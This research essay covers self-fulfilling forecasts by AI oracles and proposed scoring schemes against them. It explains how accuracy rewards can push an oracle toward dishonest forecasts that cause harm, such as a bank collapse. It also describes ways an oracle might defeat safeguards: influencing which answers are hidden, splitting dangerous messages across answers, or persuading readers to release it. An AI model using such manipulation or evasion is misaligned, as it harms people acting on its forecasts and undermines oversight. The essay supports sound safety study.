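Under squared-error scoring, the loss is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the bank fails and 0 if it survives. A lower loss is better. If the bank's real chance of failing is q, the expected loss is

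q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p².

For the self-consistent forecast, p and q are both 0.6. The loss is 0.4² = 0.16 if the bank fails and 0.6² = 0.36 if it survives, so the expected loss is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24.

If the oracle forecasts 0, the chance of failure drops to 0.12. The loss is 1 if the bank fails and 0 if it survives, so the expected loss is 0.12. If the oracle forecasts 1, the chance of failure rises to 0.12 + 0.8 = 0.92. The loss is now 1 only if the bank survives, so the expected loss is 1 − 0.92 = 0.08.

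The best-scoring forecast is therefore that the bank is certain to fail. This forecast is dishonest, because by the oracle's own estimate the bank still has an 8% chance of surviving. It is also harmful, because it raises the chance of failure from 60% to 92%.

The expected loss can be rewritten as (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which shows where the advantage comes from. The first term is the penalty for giving a forecast p that differs from the true chance q. The second is the uncertainty that remains even for a forecaster who knows q exactly, and it is largest when q is 0.5.

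| Forecast p | Chance of failure q | Penalty for misstatement | Remaining uncertainty | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | 0.014 | 0.106 | 0.12 |
| 0.3 | 0.36 | 0.004 | 0.230 | 0.234 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.240 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 | 0.84 | 0.004 | 0.134 | 0.138 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.006 | 0.074 | 0.08 |

The penalty is tiny in every row, but the uncertainty varies widely. When forecasts have no influence, q is fixed, and the forecaster can only reduce the penalty. Here the forecaster can also make the event easier to predict, which lowers its expected loss far more. The honest forecast scores almost as badly as the worst possible forecast, about 0.47, which has an expected loss of 0.25.

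A forecast of 0 would also have been slightly dishonest, but it would have left the bank with an 88% chance of surviving. A forecast of 1 scores 0.04 better, but it raises the bank's chance of failing by 80 percentage points. The scoring rule doesn't account for whether failure is good or bad.

Track records would mislead the owners. Suppose two oracles each forecast the fate of 100 separate banks like this one. The honest oracle forecasts a 60% chance of failure each time, and about 60 of its banks fail. The other forecasts certain failure each time, and about 92 fail. Anyone who compares the oracles' average losses, 0.24 and 0.08, will conclude that the second is a much better forecaster. Checking whether its stated probabilities match the frequencies would reveal the gap between 100 and 92, but not the 32 extra failures its forecasts caused.

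### Why proper scoring rules lose their guarantee

Squared error is a strictly proper scoring rule. If S(p, q) is the expected score for forecasting p when the real chance is q, with higher scores now better, a rule is strictly proper when S(q, q) > S(p, q) for every p other than q. This definition compares forecasts with q held fixed. When the forecast influences the real chance, a forecaster that maximises its score compares values of S(p, f(p)), where both numbers change together, and the definition doesn't cover that comparison.

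Switching to another proper rule does not solve the problem in the bank example. The logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, is also strictly proper. Its negative is the standard training loss for large language models, though whether such training produces forecasters that exploit their influence is a separate question. The penalty under this rule is unlimited when a forecaster is certain and wrong, so a forecast of 1 is too risky. But the best-scoring forecast for the bank is still about 0.97, which raises the chance of failure to about 90%.

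A general property of proper scoring rules explains this. Let G(q) be the expected score of an honest forecaster when the real chance is q. For every strictly proper rule, G is a curve that bends upwards, and S(p, q) is the height at q of the line that touches the curve at p:

S(p, q) = G(p) + G′(p)(q − p).

The touching line lies below the curve everywhere except at p. With q fixed, the forecaster therefore does best by choosing p = q. If instead q = f(p), and both curves are smooth, the score changes with the forecast at the rate

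G″(p)(f(p) − p) + G′(p)f′(p).

At a self-consistent forecast, f(p) − p is zero, so the first term vanishes, leaving G′(p)f′(p). A small departure from honesty there barely reduces accuracy, but it changes the event's probability, and a change in one direction or the other improves the forecaster's expected score. The incentive disappears only if the forecast has no influence at that point or if G is flat there. Under squared error, G is flat only at 0.5. For the bank, the expected score changes at a rate of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 at 0.6, so forecasting 61% instead of 60% improves it by about 0.0016.

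Chan proves a version of this for scoring rules that treat the two outcomes alike. In the drift model, an honest forecast is never the best unless it is 0, 0.5 or 1, even if the forecaster also expects a penalty that grows with the size of the lie. The forecaster overstates an original chance above a half and understates one below a half.

The direction of the distortion depends on how people react. Chan also models elections in which a very confident forecast keeps the favourite's supporters at home and makes the race closer. If the favourite starts with an 80% chance of winning and the forecaster announces 80%, the real chance falls to 69%. The self-consistent forecast, which matches the chance it produces, is about 73%. But the announcement that scores best under squared error is about 68%, which leaves the real chance at 76%. The forecaster gains by announcing less confidence than it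 has, because a lower forecast keeps the election more predictable.

Oesterheld and colleagues show that this failure can occur under any strictly proper scoring rule. For any self-consistent forecast that gives every outcome some chance, people could react to forecasts in a way that makes that forecast the only self-consistent one but still lets a different forecast score better. This can happen even when people react mildly, so that the real chances always move by less than the forecast does.

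To find out whether such cases are rare, Oesterheld and colleagues also consider reactions drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions. They prove that, with probability 1, no forecast that gives every outcome a nonzero probability is both self-consistent and the best-scoring one. With two outcomes, such a forecast could be both only if G′(p)f′(p), the term that remains at a self-consistent forecast, were exactly zero, which almost never happens for a random smooth reaction. The theorem does not cover forecasts of complete certainty, which can be both. For example, if a forecast of certain failure always brought the bank down, that forecast would be self-consistent and receive a perfect score.

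### How large can the error get?

The expression for the rate also gives the size of the error. At a best-scoring forecast strictly between 0 and 1, the rate is zero, so

|f(p) − p| = |f′(p)| × |G′(p)| / G″(p).

Oesterheld and colleagues extend this to any number of outcomes, where the right-hand side becomes an upper bound on the error. The bound grows with the forecaster's influence and with how steeply the reward rises with certainty, and it shrinks as the penalty for misstatement gets sharper. Under squared error with two outcomes, the bound is the influence multiplied by the forecast's distance from 0.5, so the error is never more than half the influence.

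We can calculate the best-scoring forecast at different levels of influence for a bank that starts with a 60% chance of failing. An influence of 0.1 means the real chance moves by 1 percentage point when the forecast moves by 10.

| Influence | Best-scoring forecast | Resulting chance of failure | Error | Upper bound on the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
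| 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.40 |

A forecaster with little influence stays close to the truth, so forecasts that few people read are less of a concern. Once influence reaches about 0.44, however, the best-scoring forecast for this bank is certain failure. The error then shrinks again as influence grows, because the event follows the forecast more closely. The error is therefore a poor measure of harm, since the most influential forecaster in the table does the most damage to the bank but is more accurate than the two listed above it.

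Oesterheld and colleagues found that, with squared error and two outcomes, some starting chance produces an error as large as the bound allows for any influence up to 0.5. For example, if the influence is 0.5 and the bank's starting chance of failure is just above 50%, the best-scoring forecast is certain failure, while the real chance is only about 75%.

They also bound the distance between the best-scoring forecast and the self-consistent one when the influence, α, is below 1. Under squared error with two outcomes, the distance is at most α/(2(1 − α)). This limit is about 6 percentage points at an influence of 0.1 and 50 points at 0.5. At 0.8 it is 200 points, which doesn't constrain the forecast because two probabilities can differ by at most 100 points.

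Oesterheld and colleagues also generated 1,000 random linear reactions to forecasts over five possible outcomes. They dropped 52 because the computation took too long. In the other 948, the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the real probabilities was 0.10, which could mean overstating one outcome by 7 points and understating another by the same amount. In a quarter of cases, the distance was above 0.138. The theoretical bound was usually much larger than the actual error. These figures show that sizeable errors can occur without a contrived example, but we can't use them to predict how far off a real oracle would be, because nobody knows how closely real reactions resemble random linear ones.

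In this analysis, the forecaster can predict how people will react to its forecasts, but its owners cannot. If the owners knew the function f, they could infer from a forecast of certain failure that the real chance was 92%. But once the bank's customers learned to make the same inference, they would react differently to the forecast, and f would change.

For events with two outcomes, designers can create a proper scoring rule that makes the error as small as they like, though it has practical drawbacks. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no proper rule can do this for three or more outcomes if the designers know only a limit on the forecaster's influence. Even when that influence is small, the smallest error that any rule can guarantee grows at least in proportion to it.

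### When several forecasts are honest

An honest forecaster may still have a choice. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a bank whose chance of failing is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The last part is zero when p is 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, so this bank has three self-consistent forecasts. If the newspaper prints 10%, most customers stay calm and the chance of failure is 10%. If it prints 90%, enough customers panic to raise the chance of failure to 90%.

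Under squared error, the best-scoring forecast is again certain failure, which has an expected loss of 0.054 and raises the real chance to 94.6%. If the owners could restrict the oracle to self-consistent forecasts, the expected loss would be the remaining uncertainty, which is 0.24 for the forecast of 60%. It is 0.09 for each of the other two, so they score the same even though one leaves the bank probably safe and the other probably ruins it.

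Either answer would be honest, and whichever one the oracle gave would be correct. Oesterheld and colleagues would therefore like oracles either to ignore their influence on the world or to choose good self-consistent forecasts over bad ones. They also suggest asking an oracle that reports self-consistent forecasts only those questions that have a single such forecast, and a desirable one. The bank's owners would have to know how its customers react to tell that the question was unsafe.

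## Would a predictor trained only for accuracy do this?

The oracle that forecast certain failure for the bank chose its answer by comparing the scores that different forecasts would get. Few people would deliberately build such a system, but many would train an oracle to be as accurate as possible. According to *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, judging oracles by their accuracy gives them an incentive to make the world more predictable. Whether a system learns this incentive in training depends on where the outcomes in the training data come from.

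*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) describes a coin whose chance of landing heads depends on the forecast. In one version of the example, the chance is 70% if nobody publishes a forecast, and it rises by 0.2 percentage points for each point by which a published forecast exceeds 50%. The score is again squared error, so lower is better. Three ways of training a forecaster on this coin lead to three different forecasts.

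| What the forecaster learns from | Forecast of heads | Real chance once published | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old tosses, from before anyone published a forecast | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Tosses that followed its own earlier forecasts, with repeated retraining | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| The scores of its published forecasts | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

### Learning from a fixed record

Training a forecaster on old tosses finds the forecast p that minimizes the sum of (y − p)², where each y is a recorded outcome. No choice of p can change any y, so being persuasive doesn't improve a forecast's score. The best fit is the recorded frequency, 70%. If someone then publishes that forecast, it turns out to be 4 points too low.

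A forecaster with no incentive to influence anything can still do harm. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) mentions a medical model that rated asthmatic patients at lower risk from pneumonia. These patients had done better in the records because they had received more aggressive care. Doctors who trusted the model and treated these patients less aggressively would have made its forecast false.

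*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, points out that a language model trained mostly on existing text has no incentive either to account for the influence of its own forecasts or to ignore it. Its forecasts never affected the training data, and the data also contain no case in which one of its forecasts should have changed the world but didn't. The model's behaviour once people read its forecasts therefore depends on how it generalises. Its training text probably includes people reasoning about the effects of their own predictions, and it may have learned to reason in the same way.

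### Retraining on the results

Many predictive models are retrained on new data, which their earlier predictions may have influenced. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a bank whose model rates a loan applicant as risky. The bank then charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely, and the outcome goes into the data for the next model. Companies often retrain models when the data seem to have drifted, without checking whether the previous model caused the drift.

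For the coin, each retraining sets the new forecast to the frequency of heads that followed the old one:

new forecast = 0.6 + 0.2 × old forecast.

Starting from 50%, the forecasts run 70%, 74%, 74.8% and so on towards 75%, where retraining changes nothing. Perdomo and colleagues call such a point performatively stable, meaning that the model is the best fit to the data that its own use produces. For a single probability, this is the self-consistent forecast of the 1954 papers. Retraining approaches it without searching for it, since each round takes the outcomes as given.

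They prove that retraining reaches a unique stable point under three conditions. The loss must be strongly convex, which means that it curves upwards everywhere with a curvature of at least some positive constant γ. Its slope must not change faster than a rate β when the model or the data change. And when the model's parameters change by some distance, the distribution of the data must move by at most ε times that distance, where ε is less than γ/β. Each retraining then multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. For a single probability under squared error, γ and β are equal, so the real chance only has to move by less than the forecast does.

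If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle. In one of their examples, the outcome is always 0 when the forecast is at least one half and always 1 when it is lower, so the forecasts alternate between 1 and 0 forever. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that even when all the conditions hold, the process reaches the stable point only in the limit, so in practice people stop once the updates become small enough.

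The stable forecast for the coin matches the real chance of heads, but it doesn't have the lowest loss. A forecast of 83% scores better, even though it overstates the real chance by almost 7 points, because it makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict. If μ is the coin's own lean towards heads (0.2 here) and ε is the influence of the forecast (also 0.2), the stable forecast is μ/(1 − ε) above one half and the best-scoring forecast is μ/(1 − 2ε) above one half. The two coincide only if the forecast has no influence. Perdomo and colleagues also prove a general upper limit, proportional to ε, on the distance between them. In the earlier bank example, where influence was strong, retraining would have led to a forecast of 60%, which matched the real chance but was far from the forecast of certain failure that scored best.

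Retraining can still settle at a bad stable point. For the bank with self-consistent forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90%, retraining that starts slightly above 60% drifts up to 90%, and retraining that starts slightly below drifts down to 10%. A small error in the first model therefore determines whether the bank probably survives. The same problem can affect a shop that orders exactly as many loaves as its model forecasts it will sell. If customers want 200 and the model forecasts 100, the shop sells 100, so the forecast is exactly right and retraining will never change it.

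### Rewarding the published forecast

Reinforcement learning on the scores of published forecasts favours the third row of the table. With f(p) again as the real chance after a forecast p, the rate of change worked out earlier becomes, for the expected squared error,

2(p − f(p)) + f′(p)(1 − 2p).

Retraining responds only to the first term, which is zero when the forecast is honest. The second term is the effect of the forecast on how predictable the event is. Reinforcement learning responds to both terms because it strengthens whatever scored well, regardless of why. At a forecast of 75%, the first term is zero and the second is 0.2 × (−0.5) = −0.1, so a higher forecast lowers the loss. The two terms cancel at a forecast of 83%.

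The forecaster doesn't need any information about whether anyone reads its forecasts. It only has to vary them a little and receive a score for each. But when its influence is weak, the advantage is easy to miss. The difference in loss between 75% and 83% is only 0.004, and luck changes the loss on a single toss by far more than that. It takes about 29,000 scored forecasts at each level for the difference to reach twice its standard error, a common threshold for telling a real difference from chance. For the strongly influenced bank, 13 at each level are enough. Real questions also differ from one another, which adds noise. This kind of training should therefore find strong influence long before weak influence.

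### The Predict-O-Matic

Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) is about a forecasting machine whose makers want only accuracy. As *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World* recounts, the machine ends up interfering with the world in ways that nobody intended. The story can be set out as an argument:

1. People act on the machine's answers, so the answers shape events. "If it says stocks will rise, they'll rise."
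2. For some questions, several different answers would therefore each come true if the machine gave them.
3. Accuracy is the only standard, and it doesn't distinguish a good outcome from a bad one.
4. A process that keeps whatever proved accurate will keep answers that help to make themselves true, especially those that leave little to chance.
5. Over time, the machine's answers push the world towards being easier to predict.

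The fourth step is the weak one, because it assumes that the consequences of the machine's answers affect its training. An engineer in the story says that, for the machine, giving an answer is the same as expecting an observation. If so, the probability of an event given that the machine predicts it is the probability of the event given the event. That is always 1, so the machine can't use it to work out which of its answers people would make true.

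John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, objected that a predictor has no forecast to take into account until it has finished making one. He gave the analogy of a stock analyst who thinks a share is overpriced, realises that saying so in a column would lower the price, and looks for something to write that will still be true after publication. Ordinary prediction doesn't include that extra search. Maxwell also expected a learning system to treat data about itself like data about anything else, without identifying itself as the subject.

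Hubinger replied that training tends to favour simple models. A model that needs to represent its own forecasting could save space by using the same mechanism to forecast and to represent itself, and would then in effect recognise itself. Maxwell answered that most training data contain no information about the model.

In another reply, Lukas Finnveden traced the disagreement to how the system is trained. He agreed that training on a fixed set of situations and outcomes does not push a system towards self-fulfilling answers. But he argued that if the system makes forecasts in the real world and its loss depends on what happens afterwards, training will favour versions that find such answers. Maxwell said this sounded more like reinforcement learning, which was not the design he had in mind. Finnveden thought people might set up such training by accident, believing they were only fitting data.

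Vanessa Kosoy showed that a predictor can come to favor self-fulfilling answers even if it does not model its own influence. Her predictor announces either A or B. If it announces A, A happens 99% of the time, and if it announces B, B always happens. The predictor treats A as having a fixed probability, estimates that probability from past outcomes, and announces A with that probability. If it announces A half the time, A happens 49.5% of the time, so its estimate falls slightly and it announces A slightly less often. In the long run it announces only B. This shift again comes from retraining, and it is slow. If the predictor re-estimated the probability from scratch in each round, it would need about 390 rounds to get from 50% to 1%.

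Demski pointed to a loop of this kind between a machine and one person. The person often asks the machine what they will do next, and tends to do whatever it says. The predictions that work best as suggestions become entrenched, and the person's behaviour grows more regular. This produces a self-consistent forecast without either of them searching for one.

### The perverse donor

Stuart Armstrong worried more about where a self-confirming forecast lies than about how a predictor reaches it. In *Predicting perverse donors*, a donor has written a cheque for £1,000,000 but first asks the recipient to predict the amount. The donor then writes a new cheque for £1 less than whatever the recipient predicts, so the only accurate prediction is £0. If the donor instead adds £1, up to a limit of £2,000,000, the only accurate prediction is £2,000,000. The original cheque doesn't matter in either case.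 Someone who met such donors repeatedly and kept correcting the forecast would end up at one extreme or the other because of the feedback alone.

The result depends on the donor following the prediction completely. If the donor moved halfway from the original amount to the prediction and then subtracted £1, the self-confirming prediction would be £999,998. If the donor moved 99.9% of the way before subtracting £1, it would be £999,000. The forecast goes to the extreme only when the influence reaches 1, meaning the donor moves all the way to the prediction, and the guarantee of Perdomo and colleagues also ends at that point. Armstrong concedes that real donors are seldom so sensitive, and that self-fulfilling predictions mostly change outcomes that were already uncertain.

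He is more concerned about predictions that give people new ideas. The owner of a profitable company asks an AI to forecast next year's profit, and it answers zero. The owner concludes that something is badly wrong and closes the company, so the profit is zero. If the AI had answered ten million, the owner might have searched for the one project that could earn that much and put all the company's money into it.

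One commenter objected that a simple predictor trained on past sequences could never discover manipulative forecasts, because its training data contains nothing like them. Armstrong agreed that a system that had only ever made ordinary stock market forecasts was unlikely to suddenly make a highly manipulative one. But people adjust their behaviour a little even to ordinary forecasts, and he feared that a system could learn from those reactions and gradually become manipulative. To learn this way, the system must be trained on outcomes that its own forecasts have influenced.

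### Predictors that reason about their influence

*Conditioning Predictive Models* considers what could happen if a model trained on past text did take its own influence into account. It might guess roughly what it and other predictors will say instead of reasoning it through. This isn't necessarily dangerous, but nobody knows what forecasts it would lead to. The model might also look for a forecast that will be right once people have read it. If it selects for accuracy, it will choose a forecast whose outcome is almost certain, and, as with the bank, that forecast may be slightly wrong. Hubinger and colleagues, who note that dead people are easier to predict than living ones, worry that this would push the world towards predictability in general.

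People who read a forecast of disaster might refuse to bring it about. Hubinger and colleagues see two problems with relying on their refusal. It favours futures that look good to readers, who are poor judges of complicated futures. Readers may also fulfil a forecast that none of them likes. If a trusted model predicts that a share price will fall, each shareholder does better by selling, even though all of them would prefer the price to rise.

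They consider it plausible that models will generally try to maximise accuracy, and dangerous if it happens, but they don't assume it. Learning from a fixed record doesn't reward a model either for doing this or for not doing it, so their case depends on how the model generalises, which theory alone can't settle.

### Hidden incentives

Krueger and colleagues tested how easily a change in training can make a learner act on an incentive to influence its own data. They call an incentive present if a behaviour would improve the score, and hidden if the learner does not act on it. Their tests reward changing future data, but a learner that considers only its current score should miss that reward.

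In one test, a learner predicts two random numbers, each with an average of 0, so the best prediction is 0 for both. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes constant on the next step, which makes it easy to predict. The learner can therefore reduce its error on the next step by making a worse prediction now.

The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting scores half a point more than cooperating on the current step but lowers the next step's score by a full point. An agent that always defects therefore averages −0.5 per step, while one that always cooperates averages 0. The researchers trained agents to maximize only the current step's score, so they should defect.

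Learners trained in the ordinary way almost always passed both tests. The failures appeared when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which trains many learners side by side and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth, then randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. With large populations, learners often accepted a lower score now for a higher one later. The score and the basic learning rule had not changed, but learners that had happened to make their own future easier were scoring well by the time of selection, so they were copied.

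Q-learning also failed the prisoner's dilemma test without selection over a longer period. In three of five runs with no population, it cooperated about 80–90% of the time. An agent that cooperates now has usually just cooperated, and that earlier cooperation raises its current reward, so cooperating now looks more rewarding than it is.

The remedy they tried, called context swapping, rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment. If a learner makes the next step easier, the benefit then goes to whichever learner arrives next. This reduced the undesired behaviour to nearly the level of ordinary training, but agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time with 10 learners and selection at every step.

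Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news service that predicts which type of article each user will click on. Seeing an article on a topic makes users more interested in it, and users who don't like what they see come back less often. Population-based training made the predictions more accurate, but it also caused larger changes in users' interests and faster changes in the mix of users. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user was left. These extra changes appeared only with recommenders that were right more than 60% of the time. Context swapping did not work in this simulation.

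The researchers built the drift into this environment, so the experiment doesn't measure how strongly real news services change their users. It does show that selecting among models can introduce an incentive that was absent from each model's training. A company selects in a similar way if it fits several forecasting models to fixed records, publishes their forecasts, and keeps whichever model has the best results.

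### Tests with language models

The recent experiments closest to this question reward profit instead of accuracy. The survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) describes a simulation in which a trader, trained by reinforcement learning, controlled a language model's posts on a social feed. Another trader bought and sold according to the feed's mood. The first trader learned to manipulate the feed, and its profit rose by about 50%. So a learning system can discover how to profit by influencing what others believe, at least when the other trader follows a simple rule. But this trader was rewarded for the money its posts helped it make, and nobody scored the posts as forecasts.

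In other simulations, expectations became self-fulfilling without any training to influence them. The same survey describes a market of up to 1,000 artificial investors in which optimistic beliefs spread and grew into bubbles. In *Machine Spirits* (2026), some language models trading with one another drove an asset's price to as much as 14.9 times its fundamental value. The effect depended on the model. When all the traders ran on the same frontier model, they traded on the fundamental value and prices followed standard economic theory.

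Some tests can't detect whether a predictor would influence events to make its predictions come true. *PredictionMarketBench* (2026) evaluates trading agents by replaying recorded prediction markets, including the orders, trades and final outcomes. Replays make it easy to compare agents fairly, but the agents can't change the events they bet on.

There is no known direct demonstration of a language model learning, from rewards for accuracy alone, to make forecasts that cause themselves to come true. An experiment could test for this by showing a model's forecasts to simulated readers who react to them, rewarding the model when its forecasts match what happens next, and comparing it with an otherwise identical model trained on a fixed record.

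## Can forecasts be scored so that influence does not pay?

Researchers have proposed several scoring schemes meant to give oracles no reason to make their own forecasts come true, whether or not training produces oracles that do this. The bank from the earlier example is a convenient test for these schemes, because its chance of failing is 0.12 + 0.8p once a newspaper prints the forecast p. Under ordinary squared-error scoring, the oracle forecasts certain failure and the bank fails with probability 0.92.

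Owners may want a better scheme to make forecasts honest or to make them harmless. An honest forecast matches the chance of the event after people have read it, and for this bank only a forecast of 60% does this. A harmless forecast leaves the bank no more likely to fail than if the newspaper had printed nothing. Suppose customers are used to the forecasts and take a missing one as good news, so printing nothing has the same effect as a forecast of 0% and the bank has a 12% chance of failing. Printing the honest forecast then makes failure five times as likely.

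### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

The best-known proposal is the counterfactual oracle. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017, *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*) designed it for a very pessimistic case, in which the oracle has unlimited intelligence and wants to escape its confinement, and at least one possible answer would persuade its readers to let it out.

In their design, the oracle normally shuts down with a reward of 0 as soon as it has answered, and people read the answer only after that. Occasionally, at random, an "erasure" hides the answer from everyone, and an automatic system waits for the outcome and scores the answer. The oracle gains no reward by influencing readers, because any answer that people read gets a reward of 0.

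The oracle's reward is I × S(F, o), where o is its answer, F is the outcome, S is a proper scoring rule, and I is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 otherwise. A hidden answer can't affect F, so the usual guarantee of proper scoring rules holds again, and the best answer is the expected value of F given that nobody reads it. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) shows this with a diagram of two parallel worlds, one with readers and one without. The reward depends only on the world without readers, so the oracle has no incentive to influence the world with readers.

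For the bank, the oracle's best answer is 12%. Once the newspaper prints it, the real chance is 0.12 + 0.8 × 0.12 = 0.216, so the forecast is almost 10 percentage points too low, but the oracle no longer gains from frightening anyone. The size of the error depends on what happens when no forecast is published. If the bank's chance then stayed at its original 60%, the oracle would answer 60%, and that would still be correct after publication, because in this model a forecast equal to the original chance changes nothing.

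Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies. Without a published forecast, the profits ranged from 0 to 25. When a forecast was published, the company's profit became 70% of its original value plus 60% of the forecast. The network's error fell to zero in rounds where the forecasts were hidden, but not in rounds where they were published. For example, a company that would have earned 6 received a forecast of 6 and then earned 7.8. The self-consistent forecast, which would have come true when published, was 10.5, but the training did not reward the network for finding it.

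*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that stop being true once people read them. A counterfactual oracle can provide these because it describes what would happen if nobody received a warning.

### When hiding goes wrong

Nobody can use a hidden answer, so owners will want few of them, but the oracle learns only from the hidden ones. To estimate the 12% with a standard error of 2 percentage points, it needs about 264 hidden rounds, even if all the banks are alike. If the system hides one answer in a hundred, that takes about 26,400 questions. *Counterfactual Planning* suggests a way to learn without real erasures. The oracle plans for an imagined world in which its screen is always blank, and it can learn what people do in that world from occasions when they received an answer to an unrelated question.

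The oracle must also have no control over which answers the system hides. Suppose the reward in a hidden round is 1 minus the squared error. An answer of 12% then earns 0.894 if hidden, or 0.009 on average if the system hides one answer in a hundred. An oracle that could get its answer hidden every time would earn a hundred times as much. If the reward is instead minus the squared error, it is never above 0, and the oracle does best by making sure people always read its answers. Choosing the hidden rounds at random before the oracle answers, with a device it can't reach, would remove the simplest ways for it to influence which answers are hidden.

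People can also spoil the scheme. If the newspaper responds to a hidden answer by asking a second oracle, the first will predict a world in which people read the second one's answer. If the second is an ordinary accuracy-seeking oracle that forecasts certain failure, the first will answer 92%, and the bank will have an 86% chance of failing if the newspaper prints that answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore rule out asking another oracle the same question after the first answer is hidden. They also warn that a question such as "Will this treatment work?" is useful only if somebody tries the treatment in the hidden rounds, because otherwise there is no outcome to score.

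### A short list of answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, lets people read every answer but restricts the oracle to a list of answers that its owners believe to be safe. An oracle that can only answer yes or no is unlikely to persuade people to release it. Its reward must depend only on the current question, or it could spread a dangerous message over several harmless-looking answers, as could several oracles together. Suppose the owners consider messages of up to 5 bits safe but need 10 bits to pick one of 1,024 answers. They can ask two oracles for half each only if they can check and reward the first half before asking for the second.

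Limiting the oracle to a short list of answers does not protect the bank. Suppose it may say only "yes", the bank will fail, or "no", it won't. "Yes" comes true 92% of the time when given and "no" 88%, so an oracle rewarded for being right says yes. Armstrong and O'Rourke recognise the problem and recommend questions that are "top answer preserving", meaning that the best answer is the same whether or not the oracle speaks. The question about the bank does not meet this condition, because "no" would be the better answer if the oracle stayed silent. But meeting it would not be enough to protect the bank. If the bank had a 60% chance of failing when the oracle stayed silent, "yes" would be the best answer in both cases, and giving it would still raise the chance of failure to 92%.

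The owners could remove the dangerous answers. If the oracle had to choose from a list of round percentages from 0 to 90, it would choose 0, and the bank would fail with probability 0.12. But to draw up that list, the owners need to know roughly how customers react to each forecast.

### Audits

Chan considers a forecaster who pays a fine if an audit finds a false report. The further the forecast p lies from the original chance, the more likely the audit is to expose it. If the probability of exposure is the square of that distance and the fine is c, the forecaster at the bank expects to pay c(p − 0.6)², in addition to the squared-error loss. For fines above 0.6, Chan's formula gives a best forecast of

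0.6 + 0.08/(c − 0.6),

or 1 if that is lower. The largest possible squared-error loss is 1. A fine of 0.8 still leaves the oracle forecasting certain failure, a fine of 1 brings the forecast down to 80%, and a fine of 8.6 brings it down to 61%. No fine brings it to exactly 60%. Close to the truth, the benefit of a lie is proportional to its size, but the expected fine is proportional to its square, so a small enough lie always pays.

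Chan's solution is to give the forecaster a constant positive score, regardless of accuracy, minus the expected fine for misreporting. This is like giving a human expert a fixed salary with audits. If the chance of exposure is zero only for the true report and rises ever more steeply as the report moves away from it, then with any positive fine, a truthful report earns the highest expected score.

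The scheme works only if the auditor knows how far a report is from the original chance. Chan concedes that a false forecast may look as plausible as a true one, and that it is unclear how to impose such a penalty on an algorithm. Investigators can demand a financial institution's internal documents, but the nearest equivalent for an AI would be to read the estimate inside the model. This is the same unsolved problem that the vault's owners had with their reporter.

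The audit also requires forecasters to report the chance as it stood before publication. In the bank example, that is also the honest forecast. But in Chan's election model, a forecaster who reported the original 80% would pass the audit even though the favourite's chance had fallen to 69%.

### Changing the shape of the score

The limit on the forecaster's error depends on the ratio |G′(p)|/G″(p), where G is the expected score of an honest forecaster. For events with two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues make this ratio small everywhere by using an exponential curve. With G(p) = e^(Kp), the ratio is 1/K for every p. The forecaster receives

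e^(Kp)(1 + K(1 − p)) if the bank fails, and e^(Kp)(1 − Kp) if it survives.

For the bank, the best forecast is 0.6 + 4/K, as long as that is at most 1. When K is 40, the oracle forecasts 70% and the bank fails with probability 68%. When K is 400, the oracle forecasts 61%.

The drawback is that the stakes become very uneven. With K at 40, a forecaster loses almost 800 times as much for the same misstatement when the true chance is two-thirds as when it is one-half. With K at 400, the factor has 29 digits. Oesterheld and colleagues observe that nobody would pay an expert millions for accuracy near two-thirds and a few cents near one-half, and that an AI trained this way might be much worse at forecasting events with even odds. They prove that every rule with such a tight bound has this defect, and that the unevenness grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

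The exponential rule also rewards some honest forecasts more than others. For the bank with three honest forecasts (10%, 60% and 90%), the version above rewards the ruinous 90% forecast most. Designers can make it favour the 10% forecast instead by basing the exponential on the chance of survival. To do this, they need to know which outcome is bad, but not how customers react.

### Subtracting the luck

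An oracle scored by squared error gains by shrinking q(1 − q), the part of its expected loss that comes from the event's own uncertainty when the real chance is q. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, remove it by estimating it from repeated outcomes. If n similar banks receive the same forecast p, and a share s of them fails, the loss is

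(s − p)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1).

Two banks are enough. With a forecast of 60%, both banks fail with probability 0.36, for a loss of 0.16, and both survive with probability 0.16, for a loss of 0.36. Otherwise one fails and one survives, for a loss of −0.24. The average loss is 0. With a forecast of certain failure, the loss is 0 unless both banks survive, which happens with probability 0.0064, and then the loss is 1. The average loss is 0.0064, so the honest forecast has the lower average loss.

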